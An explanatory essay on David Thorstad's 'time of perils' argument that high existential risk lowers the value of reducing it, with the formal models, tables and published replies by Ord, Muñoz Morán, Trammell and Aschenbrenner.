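# David Thorstad's "time of perils" argument about the value of reducing existential risk

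## What does Thorstad argue, and how did the argument develop?

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Longtermists, who hold roughly that the best thing we can do today is to benefit people in the far future, often rank reducing this risk far above other causes such as global poverty and disease. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that ranking. He argues that a high level of existential risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it, and on most assumptions weakens that case, unless the risk will fall soon and stay low. He developed the argument at the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford and set it out most fully in *High risk, low reward* (*Philosophy & Public Affairs*, 2023).

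Thorstad sees a tension between two claims that many longtermists accept together. Existential risk pessimism is the view that existential risk this century is very high, and Thorstad uses 20% in his examples. The astronomical value thesis says that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. Most people would expect pessimism to support the thesis.

### Why high risk looks like a reason to act

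Part of that expectation comes from how much is at stake. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of the world's population with a war that kills everyone. After the first war, the survivors could recover, though it would take centuries. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, although it would kill only slightly more people, because it would also prevent every life that would have come later. Later writers, including the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, built on this idea and concluded that almost anything that helps prevent extinction has enormous value.

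The rest of the case comes from estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The astronomer Martin Rees gave 50%, though for the collapse of civilisation, which humanity might survive. If the loss is as large as Parfit thought and the chance of it is one in six, even a slight reduction in that chance looks better than nearly anything else money could buy.

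This reasoning treats the size of the loss as a fixed number, and Thorstad's objection starts there. What humanity loses by dying out this century is the future it would otherwise have had, and the length of that future depends on the risk in later centuries. In plain steps:

1. Preventing extinction this century is worth whatever would follow if humanity survived.
2. If risk is high and stays high, not much would follow, because another catastrophe would probably come within a few centuries.
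3. Reducing the risk is then worth only a modest amount, measured in centuries of human life, even if each century is better than the last.
4. The most plausible way for a pessimist to recover an astronomical value is the time of perils hypothesis, a name Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan: risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. That period has to be short, and the later risk very low.
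5. The usual arguments for this hypothesis are not good enough.
6. So pessimists lack good grounds for the astronomical value thesis.

Riley Harris, summarizing the article for the Global Priorities Institute, explains why the level of risk matters less than one would think. Halving a high risk gains little because the future is probably short, while halving a low risk protects a future that is probably long but removes only a little danger.

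### An argument on the longtermist's own terms

Most ways of resisting the astronomical value thesis involve rejecting part of the ethics behind it. One can discount the welfare of future people, deny that creating happy people makes the world better, or refuse to stake much on small probabilities of huge gains. A convinced longtermist can usually reject such premises and still accept the thesis.

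Thorstad sets these objections aside for the sake of argument. He grants expected value maximisation, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choosing the action with the highest total. He also grants totalism, the view that more good lives make a better world. In *High risk, low reward*, he says he aims to persuade the pessimist herself. Thorstad (2023) also says in *Blog update* that he himself accepts or is sympathetic to consequentialism, totalism, expected value maximisation and even fanaticism, the willingness to prefer a tiny chance of an enormous good to a certain smaller one.

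In the same post, Thorstad himself doubts that humanity faces high existential risk. His argument is therefore about which beliefs are compatible, and someone who thinks the risk is low can accept every step of it and still value risk reduction highly.

The drawback of granting the ethics is that Thorstad's argument then depends almost entirely on an empirical question about the distant future, namely whether risk will fall, how soon and how far.

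### From Ord's model to the journal article

The underlying mathematics is older than Thorstad's papers. Ord wrote an unpublished draft on how to model the value of reducing existential risk. In 2017 Thomas Adamczewski, then an undergraduate, used it to write an exposition more than twice as long, and added some extensions. Ord later published a compressed version as an appendix to *The Precipice*.

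In his March 2022 working paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad credited the model to both Ord and Adamczewski. Adamczewski publicly declined his share of the credit. He wrote that the model was definitely Ord's work, that his own contribution was mostly exposition, and that he no longer thought his extensions were worth the mathematics. Thorstad had used none of those extensions. In the journal article, he names only Ord when he introduces the model.

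The working paper already contains most of the argument. Thorstad takes Ord's basic model, changes its assumptions in four ways, and examines three reasons to expect risk to fall: that humanity will grow wiser, that richer societies will spend more on safety, and that people will settle other planets. Ord and Adamczewski had considered only futures whose value grows linearly, and Thorstad added quadratic growth.

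On 12 August 2022 Thorstad posted a version on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. He named the astronomical value thesis in this version, dropped the discussion of wisdom, and limited his negative claim to arguments that do not appeal to AI. Both papers make the same exception in a footnote, where Thorstad says that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage every risk, but that the question is too difficult to settle in a paper.

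*High risk, low reward*, the journal article, keeps the three arguments and Thorstad's replies almost word for word. It adds Parfit's two wars, a discussion of philosophical consequences, and an appendix on cubic and exponential growth. Its abstract also softens the verdict on the time of perils hypothesis from "probably false" in the working paper to "questionable". Yet the closing sections of both papers call the arguments for the hypothesis "inconclusive", and that weaker word fits their content better. Thorstad mostly criticises other people's reasons for believing the hypothesis. The main exception is a brief remark that pessimists blame today's danger on new technology, and that future technology will probably be more powerful still, so their own reasoning might suggest that risk will rise. That is a fair worry, but it does not show that the hypothesis is probably false. The difference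 between "inconclusive" and "probably false" matters to anyone who maximises expected value, because an unproven hypothesis still has some probability of being true.

### The blog series and the price of biosecurity

Thorstad started a blog around the end of 2022. He first called it Ineffective Altruism, but renamed it Reflective Altruism after finding that the original name misled readers about how serious the blog was. One of its earliest projects was a nine-part series on the working paper. Thorstad says that Parts 1 to 6 present the main argument, Part 7 applies it to the cost-effectiveness of biosecurity, Part 8 draws implications and Part 9 answers objections.

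In Part 7, Thorstad suggested that his paper could be read as exposing a common error in calculation, which is to ignore background risk. Background risk is all the existential risk that a given project does not reduce. He expanded the point in a second working paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023). Its main example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who imagined spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. They assumed that such a catastrophe would eliminate 10^16 years of human life, which is ten billion people living for another million years. On most of their figures, saving a year of life would then cost between a few cents and a few dozen dollars.

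But humanity gets a million more years only if nothing else kills it first. Call the total risk per century r and the biological part of it b. If r stays constant, cutting b by 1% in every century adds roughly 10^10 × b/r² expected years of life, compared with 10^14 × b under Millett and Snyder-Beattie's method. With r at 20%, the project therefore costs about 400 times as much per year of life as they estimated. With r at 1%, the two methods happen to give the same result.

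The original estimate also assumes that $250 billion lowers biological risk in every century for a million years. Thorstad thinks it more realistic to count only the effect on the present century, which reduces the gain to about 10^10 × b/r. The table gives his results, in dollars per year of life, for two of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of biological risk.

| Biological catastrophes expected per century | Original estimate | With background risk, r = 20% | With background risk, r = 1% | This century only, r = 20% | This century only, r = 1% |
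|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 to 80 in a million | 31 to 1,600 | 12,500 to 625,000 | 30 to 1,500 | 60,000 to 3.1 million | 3,000 to 150,000 |
| 50 to 140 in a million | 18 to 50 | 7,100 to 20,000 | 18 to 50 | 35,000 to 100,000 | 1,800 to 5,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities buy a year of life for about $100. After both corrections, biosecurity costs less than that per year of life only if Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimate of biological risk (0.005 to 0.02 catastrophes per century) is combined with a total risk of just 1%.

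These figures assume that r stays the same for a million years. Thorstad mostly sets the time of perils hypothesis aside in this paper. He has acknowledged, in reply to a reader, that background risk matters less if it will be high for only a few centuries. The biosecurity example shows how much money can depend on whether the hypothesis is true, but it doesn't give a reason to reject it.

The restriction to one century reflects Thorstad's general objection to using cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. Bostrom had calculated that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives, assuming that humanity could last another billion years. Thorstad points out that a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of lasting that long requires a constant risk below about two in a million per century. For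 someone who starts from a risk of 20% per century, Bostrom's cut would therefore require a very large reduction. The remaining mistake the paper identifies is neglecting population dynamics. Standard demographic models leave a significant chance that the human population will fall well below a billion, which would leave fewer future lives to save.

### Pessimism about which centuries?

Some readers of the forum version objected to its definition of pessimism. Thorstad had defined it as the view that *per-century* risk is very high, and had cited Ord's one in six and the conference's 19% as examples. One reader pointed out that both figures cover only the period up to 2100, and doubted that the people who gave them expected a risk of about 20% in every century. Another added that Ord gives humanity an even chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe, which is impossible if the risk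 stays at 20% per century forever.

Thorstad agreed that the wording was misleading. He explained that he had tried defining pessimism as a view about this century alone, but then had to repeat the assumption of constant risk so often that the prose became clumsy and readers guessed the conclusion. Both definitions had drawn complaints, and he asked for a better one. The reader suggested presenting permanently high risk as a view that someone might hold, without attributing it to Ord or anyone else.

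*High risk, low reward* treats pessimism as a view about this century only, as the working paper had. This answers the complaint about wording and makes clear that the argument depends on risk persisting. A 20% risk this century shortens the future beyond 2100 only if the risk persists, and Ord was never committed to that. Thorstad said in the same exchange that his paper could be read as advising pessimists that they should probably believe in a time of perils. Many of them already do, so they disagree with him about whether they have good reason to.

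### Four consequences

Thorstad closes the article with four consequences for moral philosophy, which matter most if risk is high and will stay high.

*High risk, low reward* also addresses the complaint that consequentialism, which judges actions by their outcomes, demands too much. The complaint is usually that well-off people would have to give much of their savings to the poor. Considering the far future seems to make the problem worse. If existential risk is high, people must spend their wealth on reducing it, and if it is low, they must invest for their descendants, perhaps neglecting present poverty and injustice either way. According to the paper, persistent high risk weakens both of these demands because it makes future gains less likely to arrive, but the usual complaint about giving to the poor remains.

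Thorstad's conclusion undercuts a popular argument for longtermism. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill define strong longtermism as the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and does much more good there than in the near future. Reducing existential risk is one of their leading examples of such an option. If it is worth only a few centuries of human life, it may fail to meet that standard in many real decisions. Other ways of improving the far future could still meet it, though Thorstad suspects that uncertainty about how long the future will last lowers their value too.

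The article also bears on discounting, which means counting future benefits for less than present ones. Some opponents of longtermism defend pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later, but many philosophers find that hard to justify. Thorstad's models produce a discount without it, because humanity may not survive to receive future benefits. If existential risk stays at 20% per century, humanity has about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and a 1% chance of lasting twenty, so benefits that far off count for proportionally less. This is an annual rate of only about 0.2%, far below the several percent that economists commonly apply to climate damage, but over thousands of years it leaves future benefits with very little weight.

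Finally, Thorstad concludes that reducing existential risk may matter less than many pessimists think, and that their pessimism weakens their case, because the argument for reducing existential risk is strongest when the risk is low. He still allows that some projects may justify their cost through benefits to people alive today, and he sympathizes with Ord's lament that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

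## Why might a higher risk of extinction make reducing it less valuable?

### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from what he calls the Simple Model, which comes from Ord. It assumes that every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk of extinction r. It also treats all existential risk as extinction risk, so nothing of value follows a catastrophe.

A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving the present century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

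v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

With r at 20%, the future is worth 4v, or four centuries like this one. With r at 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and does nothing about later centuries. If f is 10%, a risk of 20% becomes 18%. The action has removed an amount fr of extinction risk, here two percentage points. To value it, we need to know what humanity has if it gets through the century. It has this century plus the future beyond it, which comes to v + v(1 − r)/r, or simply v/r. The gain is

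fr × v/r = fv.

The value of the reduction does not depend on the risk r. Suppose a pessimist puts the risk at 20% per century and an optimist puts it at 2%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth removes ten times as much danger on the pessimist's view, but she expects five centuries if humanity survives this one, while the optimist expects fifty. These differences cancel, so both should value the cut at a tenth of a century.

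Even removing this century's risk entirely is worth only v, the value of one century, because humanity faces the same danger again in the next. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its level is worth a trillionth of v. With ten billion people alive, that is about one year of one person's life. *High risk, low reward* suggests that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

These values are modest only by longtermist standards. A tenth of a century of life for eight billion people is 80 billion years of life. The article sets no threshold for "astronomical", so some of its conclusions about particular numbers are matters of judgement.

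### Three changes that do not rescue the pessimist

One might object to comparing proportional cuts, since getting from 20% to 10% could be much harder than getting from 2% to 1%, though both halve the risk. If f instead stands for the number of percentage points removed, the gain is fv/r. Removing one point from a 20% risk is then worth 0.05v, while removing one point from a 2% risk is worth 0.5v. This is worse for the pessimist. A proportional cut removes more risk when the risk is higher, which helps offset the shorter expected future, but a one-point cut removes the same amount at any level of risk. The gain still cannot exceed v, since nobody can remove more risk than there is.

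A more promising change is to assume that later centuries will be better than this one, since they may hold more people living longer and happier lives. The tenth century is worth 10v under linear growth, 100v under quadratic growth and 1,000v under cubic growth. The table shows the value of a 10% proportional cut in this century's risk.

| Growth in value | Formula | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
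|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | fv | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | fv/r | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | fv(2 − r)/r² | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | fv(r² − 6r + 6)/r³ | 60.5v | 73,505v | about 75 million v |

If later centuries are more valuable than earlier ones, the cut is worth more at every level of risk. The increase is far larger when the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to reach the most valuable centuries. If value grows quadratically, the cut is worth about 11,000 times as much at a risk of 0.2% as at 20%.

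The philosopher Christian Tarsney motivates cubic growth by considering a civilisation that settles space in every direction at a constant speed, so the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time. Thorstad distrusts this as a model of value. Besides his doubts about population growth, he thinks a spacefaring society would have to be very intent on expansion to keep expanding in all directions for many centuries. The expansion would also have to begin soon, because a late start adds little value when the risk is 20% per century.

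If value grows fast enough, reducing existential risk can be very valuable even when the risk is 20%. In the discussion of the forum version, Thorstad calculated that a 10% cut in risk would be worth about 1,085v if value grew with the fourth power of time, and about 24,000v if it grew with the fifth. He took this to show how much growth the pessimist needs to reach such values. That seems right, but the value of 24,000 centuries is hard to call modest, so his case depends on ruling out such growth.

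The same goes for exponential growth. If value grows faster than risk reduces the chance of survival, the expected value of the future is infinite. At 20% risk per century, growth of 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year, is enough. Thorstad answers that such growth cannot continue. If income per person grew at 2.1% a year from its present $12,000 or so, it would pass $10^100 within 110 centuries. Wealth also doesn't translate directly into welfare. Elon Musk is over a million times richer than Thorstad, but presumably not a million times better off.

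The remaining change lets an action reduce risk in later centuries too. Removing all risk for the next N centuries is worth exactly Nv, since humanity gets N safe centuries and then faces the same prospects as it does now. An international institution might plausibly lower risk for a few centuries, but it or its successors would have to last for millions of years to have a very large effect.

If someone could instead cut risk by the same fraction f in every century at once, the gain would be f/(1 − f) × v/r. At 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut lowers the risk to 18% and raises the value of the future from 4v to about 4.56v, a gain of about 0.56v. A permanent 90% cut lowers the risk to 2% and raises the value of the future to 49v, a gain of 45v. Removing all risk forever would have infinite value on this model, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

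### What changes if the danger passes

In all these variants, high risk lasts forever unless someone reduces it. The time of perils hypothesis drops that assumption. Risk stays at r for N centuries, this one included, and then falls to a much lower post-peril level r_l. Once humanity is safe, its future is worth

V_SAFE = v(1 − r_l)/r_l,

which is the Simple Model's formula with the lower risk.

The value of a cut follows as before. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect two things. One is the value of the perilous period, v[1 − (1 − r)^N]/r. The other is V_SAFE, multiplied by the chance (1 − r)^(N−1) of surviving the other perilous centuries. An action that removes fr of the risk this century is therefore worth

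fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE.

The term on the left is never more than v, so any astronomical value has to come from the term on the right, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor.

Take r = 20%, a 10% cut, a perilous period of two centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%. V_SAFE is then 999v. The left-hand term is 0.1 × (1 − 0.64), or 0.036v. The right-hand term is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 15.98v. Together they come to 16v, which is 160 times the value of the same cut in the Simple Model. (The text of the article's penultimate draft gives 160 centuries for this case, but its table and formula both give 16. The larger figure belongs to a post-peril risk of 0.01%.)

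The gain shrinks quickly as the perilous period gets longer. With everything else the same, the reduction in risk is worth 0.4v if the perilous period lasts 20 centuries and 0.1v if it lasts 50.

| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

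*High risk, low reward* illustrates the point with one person's life. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, but can expect a long and happy life if they survive it, should spend a lot on staying alive. If the same daily danger lasts for a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the days they have.

A low risk after the perilous period matters as much as a short perilous period. A fall from 20% to 1% per century would be a huge improvement by most standards, but even with that fall, a 10% cut is worth at most 1.6v in the table. These figures would be higher if value grew after the perilous period, and Thorstad accepts that the highest could become astronomical.

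### When higher risk does raise the value

In the forum version, Thorstad thought all his models suggested that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. A commenter showed that in the time of perils model, lower risk can weaken the case.

A higher r has two opposing effects on the crucial factor, fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_SAFE. A proportional cut removes more danger, but humanity is less likely to survive the rest of the perilous period. Differentiating with respect to r shows that the factor grows until r reaches 1/N and shrinks after that. A higher risk therefore makes the cut more valuable only up to a risk of 50% if the danger lasts two centuries, 20% if it lasts five, and 5% if it lasts twenty.

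The next table applies Thorstad's formula with a post-peril risk of 0.01%, for both ways of measuring a reduction.

| Perilous period | 10% cut, r = 20% | 10% cut, r = 2% | One point off, r = 20% | One point off, r = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 160v | 20v | 80v | 98v |
| 5 centuries | 82v | 18v | 41v | 92v |
| 20 centuries | 3v | 14v | 1.5v | 68v |

If the time of perils lasts two centuries, the pessimist should value a 10% cut in risk about eight times as highly as the optimist does, but if it lasts twenty centuries, only about a fifth as highly. If each instead removes one percentage point of risk, the pessimist always gains less value, though the difference is small over two centuries.

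This is because r no longer determines how long the future is likely to be. In the Simple Model, anyone who thinks this century is dangerous must also think that humanity will not last long. Here, two people can disagree about how dangerous this century is and still expect nearly the same future once the danger has passed.

If the time of perils is short, the effect of pessimism therefore depends on what a given amount of money or effort achieves. If it removes a fixed share of the risk, pessimism makes reducing risk more valuable. If it removes a fixed number of percentage points, pessimism makes reducing risk slightly less valuable. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán uses proportional cuts because each further cut then removes fewer percentage points than the last, and he finds such diminishing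 returns realistic. Diminishing returns are plausible when the risk comes from a lack of basic precautions, but less so when it comes from a technology that nobody knows how to control. Neither he nor Thorstad offers data on costs. So the general claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk is secure only for people who expect the danger to last. Someone who expects a short time of perils can consistently think that a greater danger now is a stronger reason to act.

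### Are constant risk and steady growth reasonable assumptions?

Mark Xu, another reader of the forum version, thought much of the result came from holding risk constant, even after the time of perils. Thorstad treats a post-peril risk of 0.01% per century as very low. But at that rate humanity has practically no chance of surviving for ten billion years, which Xu found absurd. Engineers make aeroplanes and rockets far safer than their first designs, and Xu expected a civilisation that was trying to survive to be harder to break than an aeroplane. Xu also thought a larger population should be harder to wipe out completely, unless a single person could destroy everyone, in which case more people would mean more danger.

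Thorstad doubted that population growth would be enough to reverse his conclusions. He also replied that humanity has a real chance of surviving forever only if risk keeps falling, in most models at an exponential rate or faster. But a somewhat slower decline is enough, as long as the risks of all future centuries add up to a finite total. For example, if risk is 20% this century, 5% in the next, 2.2% in the third, and continues to equal 20% divided by the square of the century's number, humanity has about a 70% chance of never going extinct.

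Still, a risk that falls this fast is a version of the time of perils. Thorstad makes this point about declining risk in general, and adds that anyone who expects a decline must explain it, since advancing technology is supposed to drive the risk. His reply does not refute Xu's engineering analogy as a reason to think very low risks are possible, but engineers can test and rebuild their machines, which nobody can do with a civilisation.

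Xu's objection about growth is harder to answer. Linear and quadratic growth are slow at first and never stop. Xu thought an expanding civilisation would more likely grow very quickly and then run out of room, so value would follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve towards a physical limit. If value depends on how much energy people use, the present century could be worth less than a billionth of a later one.

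Suppose that risk stays at 20% per century forever, and that each century is worth v for the next ten centuries and a billion v after that. Humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving those ten centuries, so cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth about ten million v, even though risk is as high as the pessimist fears and there is no time of perils. If the jump in value comes after fifty centuries instead, the cut is worth about 1,400v, and after a hundred centuries, about 0.12v. The pessimist therefore needs the growth to be large and to come early.

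Thorstad agreed that constant value was a bad assumption and said he had included growth to test it. He had not considered logistic growth and invited Xu to work it out. He also pointed out, correctly, that a hugely valuable future matters little if humanity is unlikely enough to reach it, but an 11% chance is far too high to cancel a billionfold increase in value. His better defence is that the rapid, lasting expansion cubic growth requires may not happen soon, or at all.

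### Twenty combinations of risk and value

In *How bad would human extinction be?*, written for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán (2023) generalised Thorstad's models to work in years instead of centuries and to accept any sequence of risks and values. He combined five paths for value, including logistic growth, with four for risk. Two of the risk paths are Thorstad's constant risk and time of perils. In the third, risk decays exponentially towards a level above zero. In the fourth, humanity passes through two "great filters", periods of high risk that are each followed by a safer period. The time of perils is the special case with only one filter.

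He also varied how long an action's effect lasts, which he calls its persistence. In one example, risk is about 0.22% a year for a century, or 20% in total, and then drops to 0.01% a year. Halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like ours. If the risk never dropped, the same action would be worth about two and a half years.

The table shows Muñoz Morán's results for a much smaller action, which lowers risk by 0.01% of its level for five years. The unit is one year of the present world, and the constant risk corresponds to 20% per century.

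| Risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Exponential decay | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |

If value never grows, the action is about 18 times as valuable under a time of perils as under constant risk. With cubic growth, it is about 160,000 times as valuable, because safety lets humanity reach the centuries in which most of the value lies. A second filter lowers these figures by only about a fifth. Exponentially falling risk barely raises the action's value at the rate Muñoz Morán chose, so risk has to fall both fast and far to make a large difference.

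The logistic column supports Xu. Under a permanent risk of 20% per century, logistic growth makes the action worth 180 years, almost exactly as much as a time of perils with quadratic growth. That figure depends on how high the limit on value is and how soon value approaches it, both of which are inputs to Muñoz Morán's model.

The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts, with diminishing returns. If risk and value stay constant, an effect that lasts 50 years is worth almost ten times as much as one that lasts five, but extending it from 500 years to 2,000 adds only about 50%. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, since politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing later anyway.

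The small five-year action has finite value in all twenty scenarios, even in an infinitely long universe, because risk never falls to zero and value never grows exponentially without limit. Rethink Priorities concludes that reducing risk has vast value only in certain scenarios, each of which needs many assumptions. In the table, the action is worth more than a century of the present world in eight scenarios and less than a year in the other twelve. Of the eight, six have a time of perils or great filters, and two have logistic growth.

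## Is there good reason to think the danger will soon pass for good?

A fall in risk from 20% to 0.01% per century is a two-thousandfold drop. Each of the three arguments that Thorstad examines in *High risk, low reward* has to explain a drop on that scale, as does the argument from advanced AI, on which many pessimists rely most.

### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity had become powerful faster than it had become wise, and that the danger would last until its wisdom caught up. Bostrom has written that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede this century and people to get used to thinking about distant probabilities and global risks. Thorstad finds this hope reasonable. But such trends are moderate and familiar, and nothing about them suggests that risk will fall by several orders of magnitude.

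In his more ambitious version, Ord treats humanity as a single agent, still in its infancy, that could acquire "civilizational virtues" such as prudence, patience and unity. A group can have traits that its members lack, so humanity could become more patient even if the average person does not. Thorstad objects that Ord explains neither why these virtues would grow nor how they would quickly reduce risk, and he examines two of them himself.

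A country with 5% of the world's population bears roughly 5% of the harm from a global catastrophe, so it would rather leave prevention to others. If all countries merged into one actor, that actor would take the whole harm into account. Thorstad reasons that this would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important as it was to the single country, which is a far smaller increase than the pessimist needs.

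This test is odd because it measures how much more people would want to reduce risk, while the hypothesis is about how far risk would fall. A twentyfold increase in incentive could cut risk by much more than a factor of twenty if only a few neglected precautions were missing, or by almost nothing if nobody knew what to do. The limit also holds only for large countries, since one with 1% of the world's people would see a hundredfold increase. And unity would remove some of the danger directly, because countries build nuclear arsenals largely out of fear of each other.

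Thorstad grants that citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations have helped governments act more patiently, for instance on climate policy, but he doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are. His doubt seems right for the next few elections but less certain over several centuries. He also allows that some combination of virtues might be enough. His numbers therefore don't establish a limit on what wisdom could achieve, though he is right that nobody has described a mechanism.

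### Paying for safety

Economists have described one reason the danger might pass. Some think that pollution rises while a poor country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to pay for a cleaner environment, a pattern known as the environmental Kuznets curve. In a 2020 working paper, the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner extended this idea to existential risk.

1. Society divides its workers between a consumption sector and a safety sector. Each sector's output depends on its technology and its workforce: C = A^α × L_c for consumption and H = B^α × L_h for safety.
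2. Risk rises with consumption output and falls with safety output: δ = δ̄ × C^ε × H^(−β).
3. As people get richer, further consumption adds less to their welfare, while survival becomes worth more because they have more to lose. A planner who maximises welfare therefore moves workers and research into safety.
4. If welfare from consumption levels off quickly enough, and consumption does not raise risk much faster than safety output lowers it, risk eventually falls exponentially towards zero.

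If ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, risk rises by about 7% when consumption and safety output both double. It falls by about 13% when consumption doubles and safety output quadruples. A poor society stays near the first case and a rich one moves towards the second, so risk rises and then falls. In between, people can destroy themselves but are not yet rich enough to spend much on safety. Aschenbrenner also warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply as the economy grows and the returns to research diminish rapidly.

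Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he raises three objections to it:

- **Consumption is the wrong culprit.** It drives climate change, but pessimists worry mostly about engineered pandemics and AI, which come from new technology. Technology enters the model as an input to both sectors, so results proved for consumption need not carry over to it.
- **Safety technology can be dangerous.** More labour alone cannot stop a large asteroid. That would take technology for deflecting asteroids, and Ord opposes developing it, because people could also use it to send an asteroid towards Earth.
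- **Societies don't allocate resources optimally.** Safety is a global public good, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Short election cycles and cognitive biases make matters worse.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model, and they say they believe the new one withstands Thorstad's criticism. It has a single level of technology, A, which sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume a share x of that and give up the rest for safety, whether by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky production. The risk at any moment is

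δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β.

New technology now raises risk directly, unless people respond by lowering x. With α = 1 and β = 2, the values in the paper's simulation, doubling technology doubles the risk if people consume everything they can. If they keep their old level of consumption and put all the gains into safety, x and the risk both halve. The curve still appears when the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. This answers Thorstad's first objection.

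The later model depends on β exceeding α, meaning that a society can always lower its risk by holding consumption steady and spending the gains from progress on safety. Otherwise, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, only a fall in consumption to zero could avert catastrophe, and that would itself destroy civilisation. Since they are asking whether faster growth makes humanity safer, this explains why they set that case aside, but it is not evidence that β is larger. Some safety technology creates dangers of its own, which is a reason to question whether β is larger. Thorstad's asteroid example shows that such technology exists but not how common it is. Vaccines and tests for new diseases look much less likely to create new dangers.

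In their simulation of the optimal policy, risk is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in roughly 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of never suffering a catastrophe caused by its own technology. On their formulas, risk then falls by only about a third each century, so it takes about twelve centuries to reach 0.1% per century. A slow decline can therefore take the place of the sudden drop in Thorstad's model, provided it starts early and continues. But the policy is demanding, because a century after risk begins to fall, people would be giving up about 70% of what they could consume. They would be consuming about twice as much as when the decline began, which makes the sacrifice easier to imagine, but it would still be hard.

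The same formulas give a rough check on Thorstad's estimate for unity. If a planner who already spends money on safety came to value survival twenty times as much, risk would fall about elevenfold, from 20% per century to around 2%. So his estimate is not far off, as long as unity affects only incentives.

The objection about bad policy remains. The planner in the model need not care much about the distant future, and in the simulation discounts it at 2% a year, so ordinary short-sightedness does not eliminate the curve. But the model has a single planner, while the real world has almost two hundred governments, each tempted to let the others pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they assume optimal policy, and cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley arguing that actual policy falls far short of it even by conventional standards.

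Thorstad remarks that slowing technology might reduce risk more than restraining consumption would. But it is doubtful that slowing technology would bring lasting safety. If the danger comes from technologies people already have, stopping progress leaves them exposed to it forever. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, even resetting the world to 1924 would mostly lead people to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the past century. In the newest version of their paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

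### Settling other planets

Sagan, Elon Musk and the astronomer Milan Ćirković have all argued that humanity must settle other worlds to survive. If people lived on many planets, it would take several disasters, not just one, to kill everyone.

Thorstad replies that settling space helps mainly with natural disasters such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. Ord puts natural risk at one in 10,000 over the next century, against a total of one in six, so eliminating it would lower the total from about 16.67% to 16.66%. Settlements might also protect people from climate change, but Ord puts that risk at only one in a thousand. Thorstad is more skeptical about the threats that worry pessimists most. He finds it hard to believe that a few Martian colonists would stop a machine able to take over Earth, or that someone able to infect every person on Earth could not get the pathogen to Mars.

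Settlement helps less if a catastrophe in one place also strikes the others. The table gives the chance that every settlement dies out in the same century if each faces a 20% risk and part of that risk comes from catastrophes that strike them all at once.

| Part of the risk that hits everyone | 1 settlement | 2 settlements | 5 settlements | 10 settlements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 0.03% | 0.00001% |
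| 1 percentage point | 20% | 4.6% | 1.03% | 1.0% |
| 10 percentage points | 20% | 11.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

A handful of self-sufficient settlements would provide nearly all the safety the pessimist needs if disasters struck each one independently, but no number would be enough if the settlements shared even one percentage point of risk. Ord himself puts the risk from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) at one in ten, and he expects it to affect nearly all planets if it affects one.

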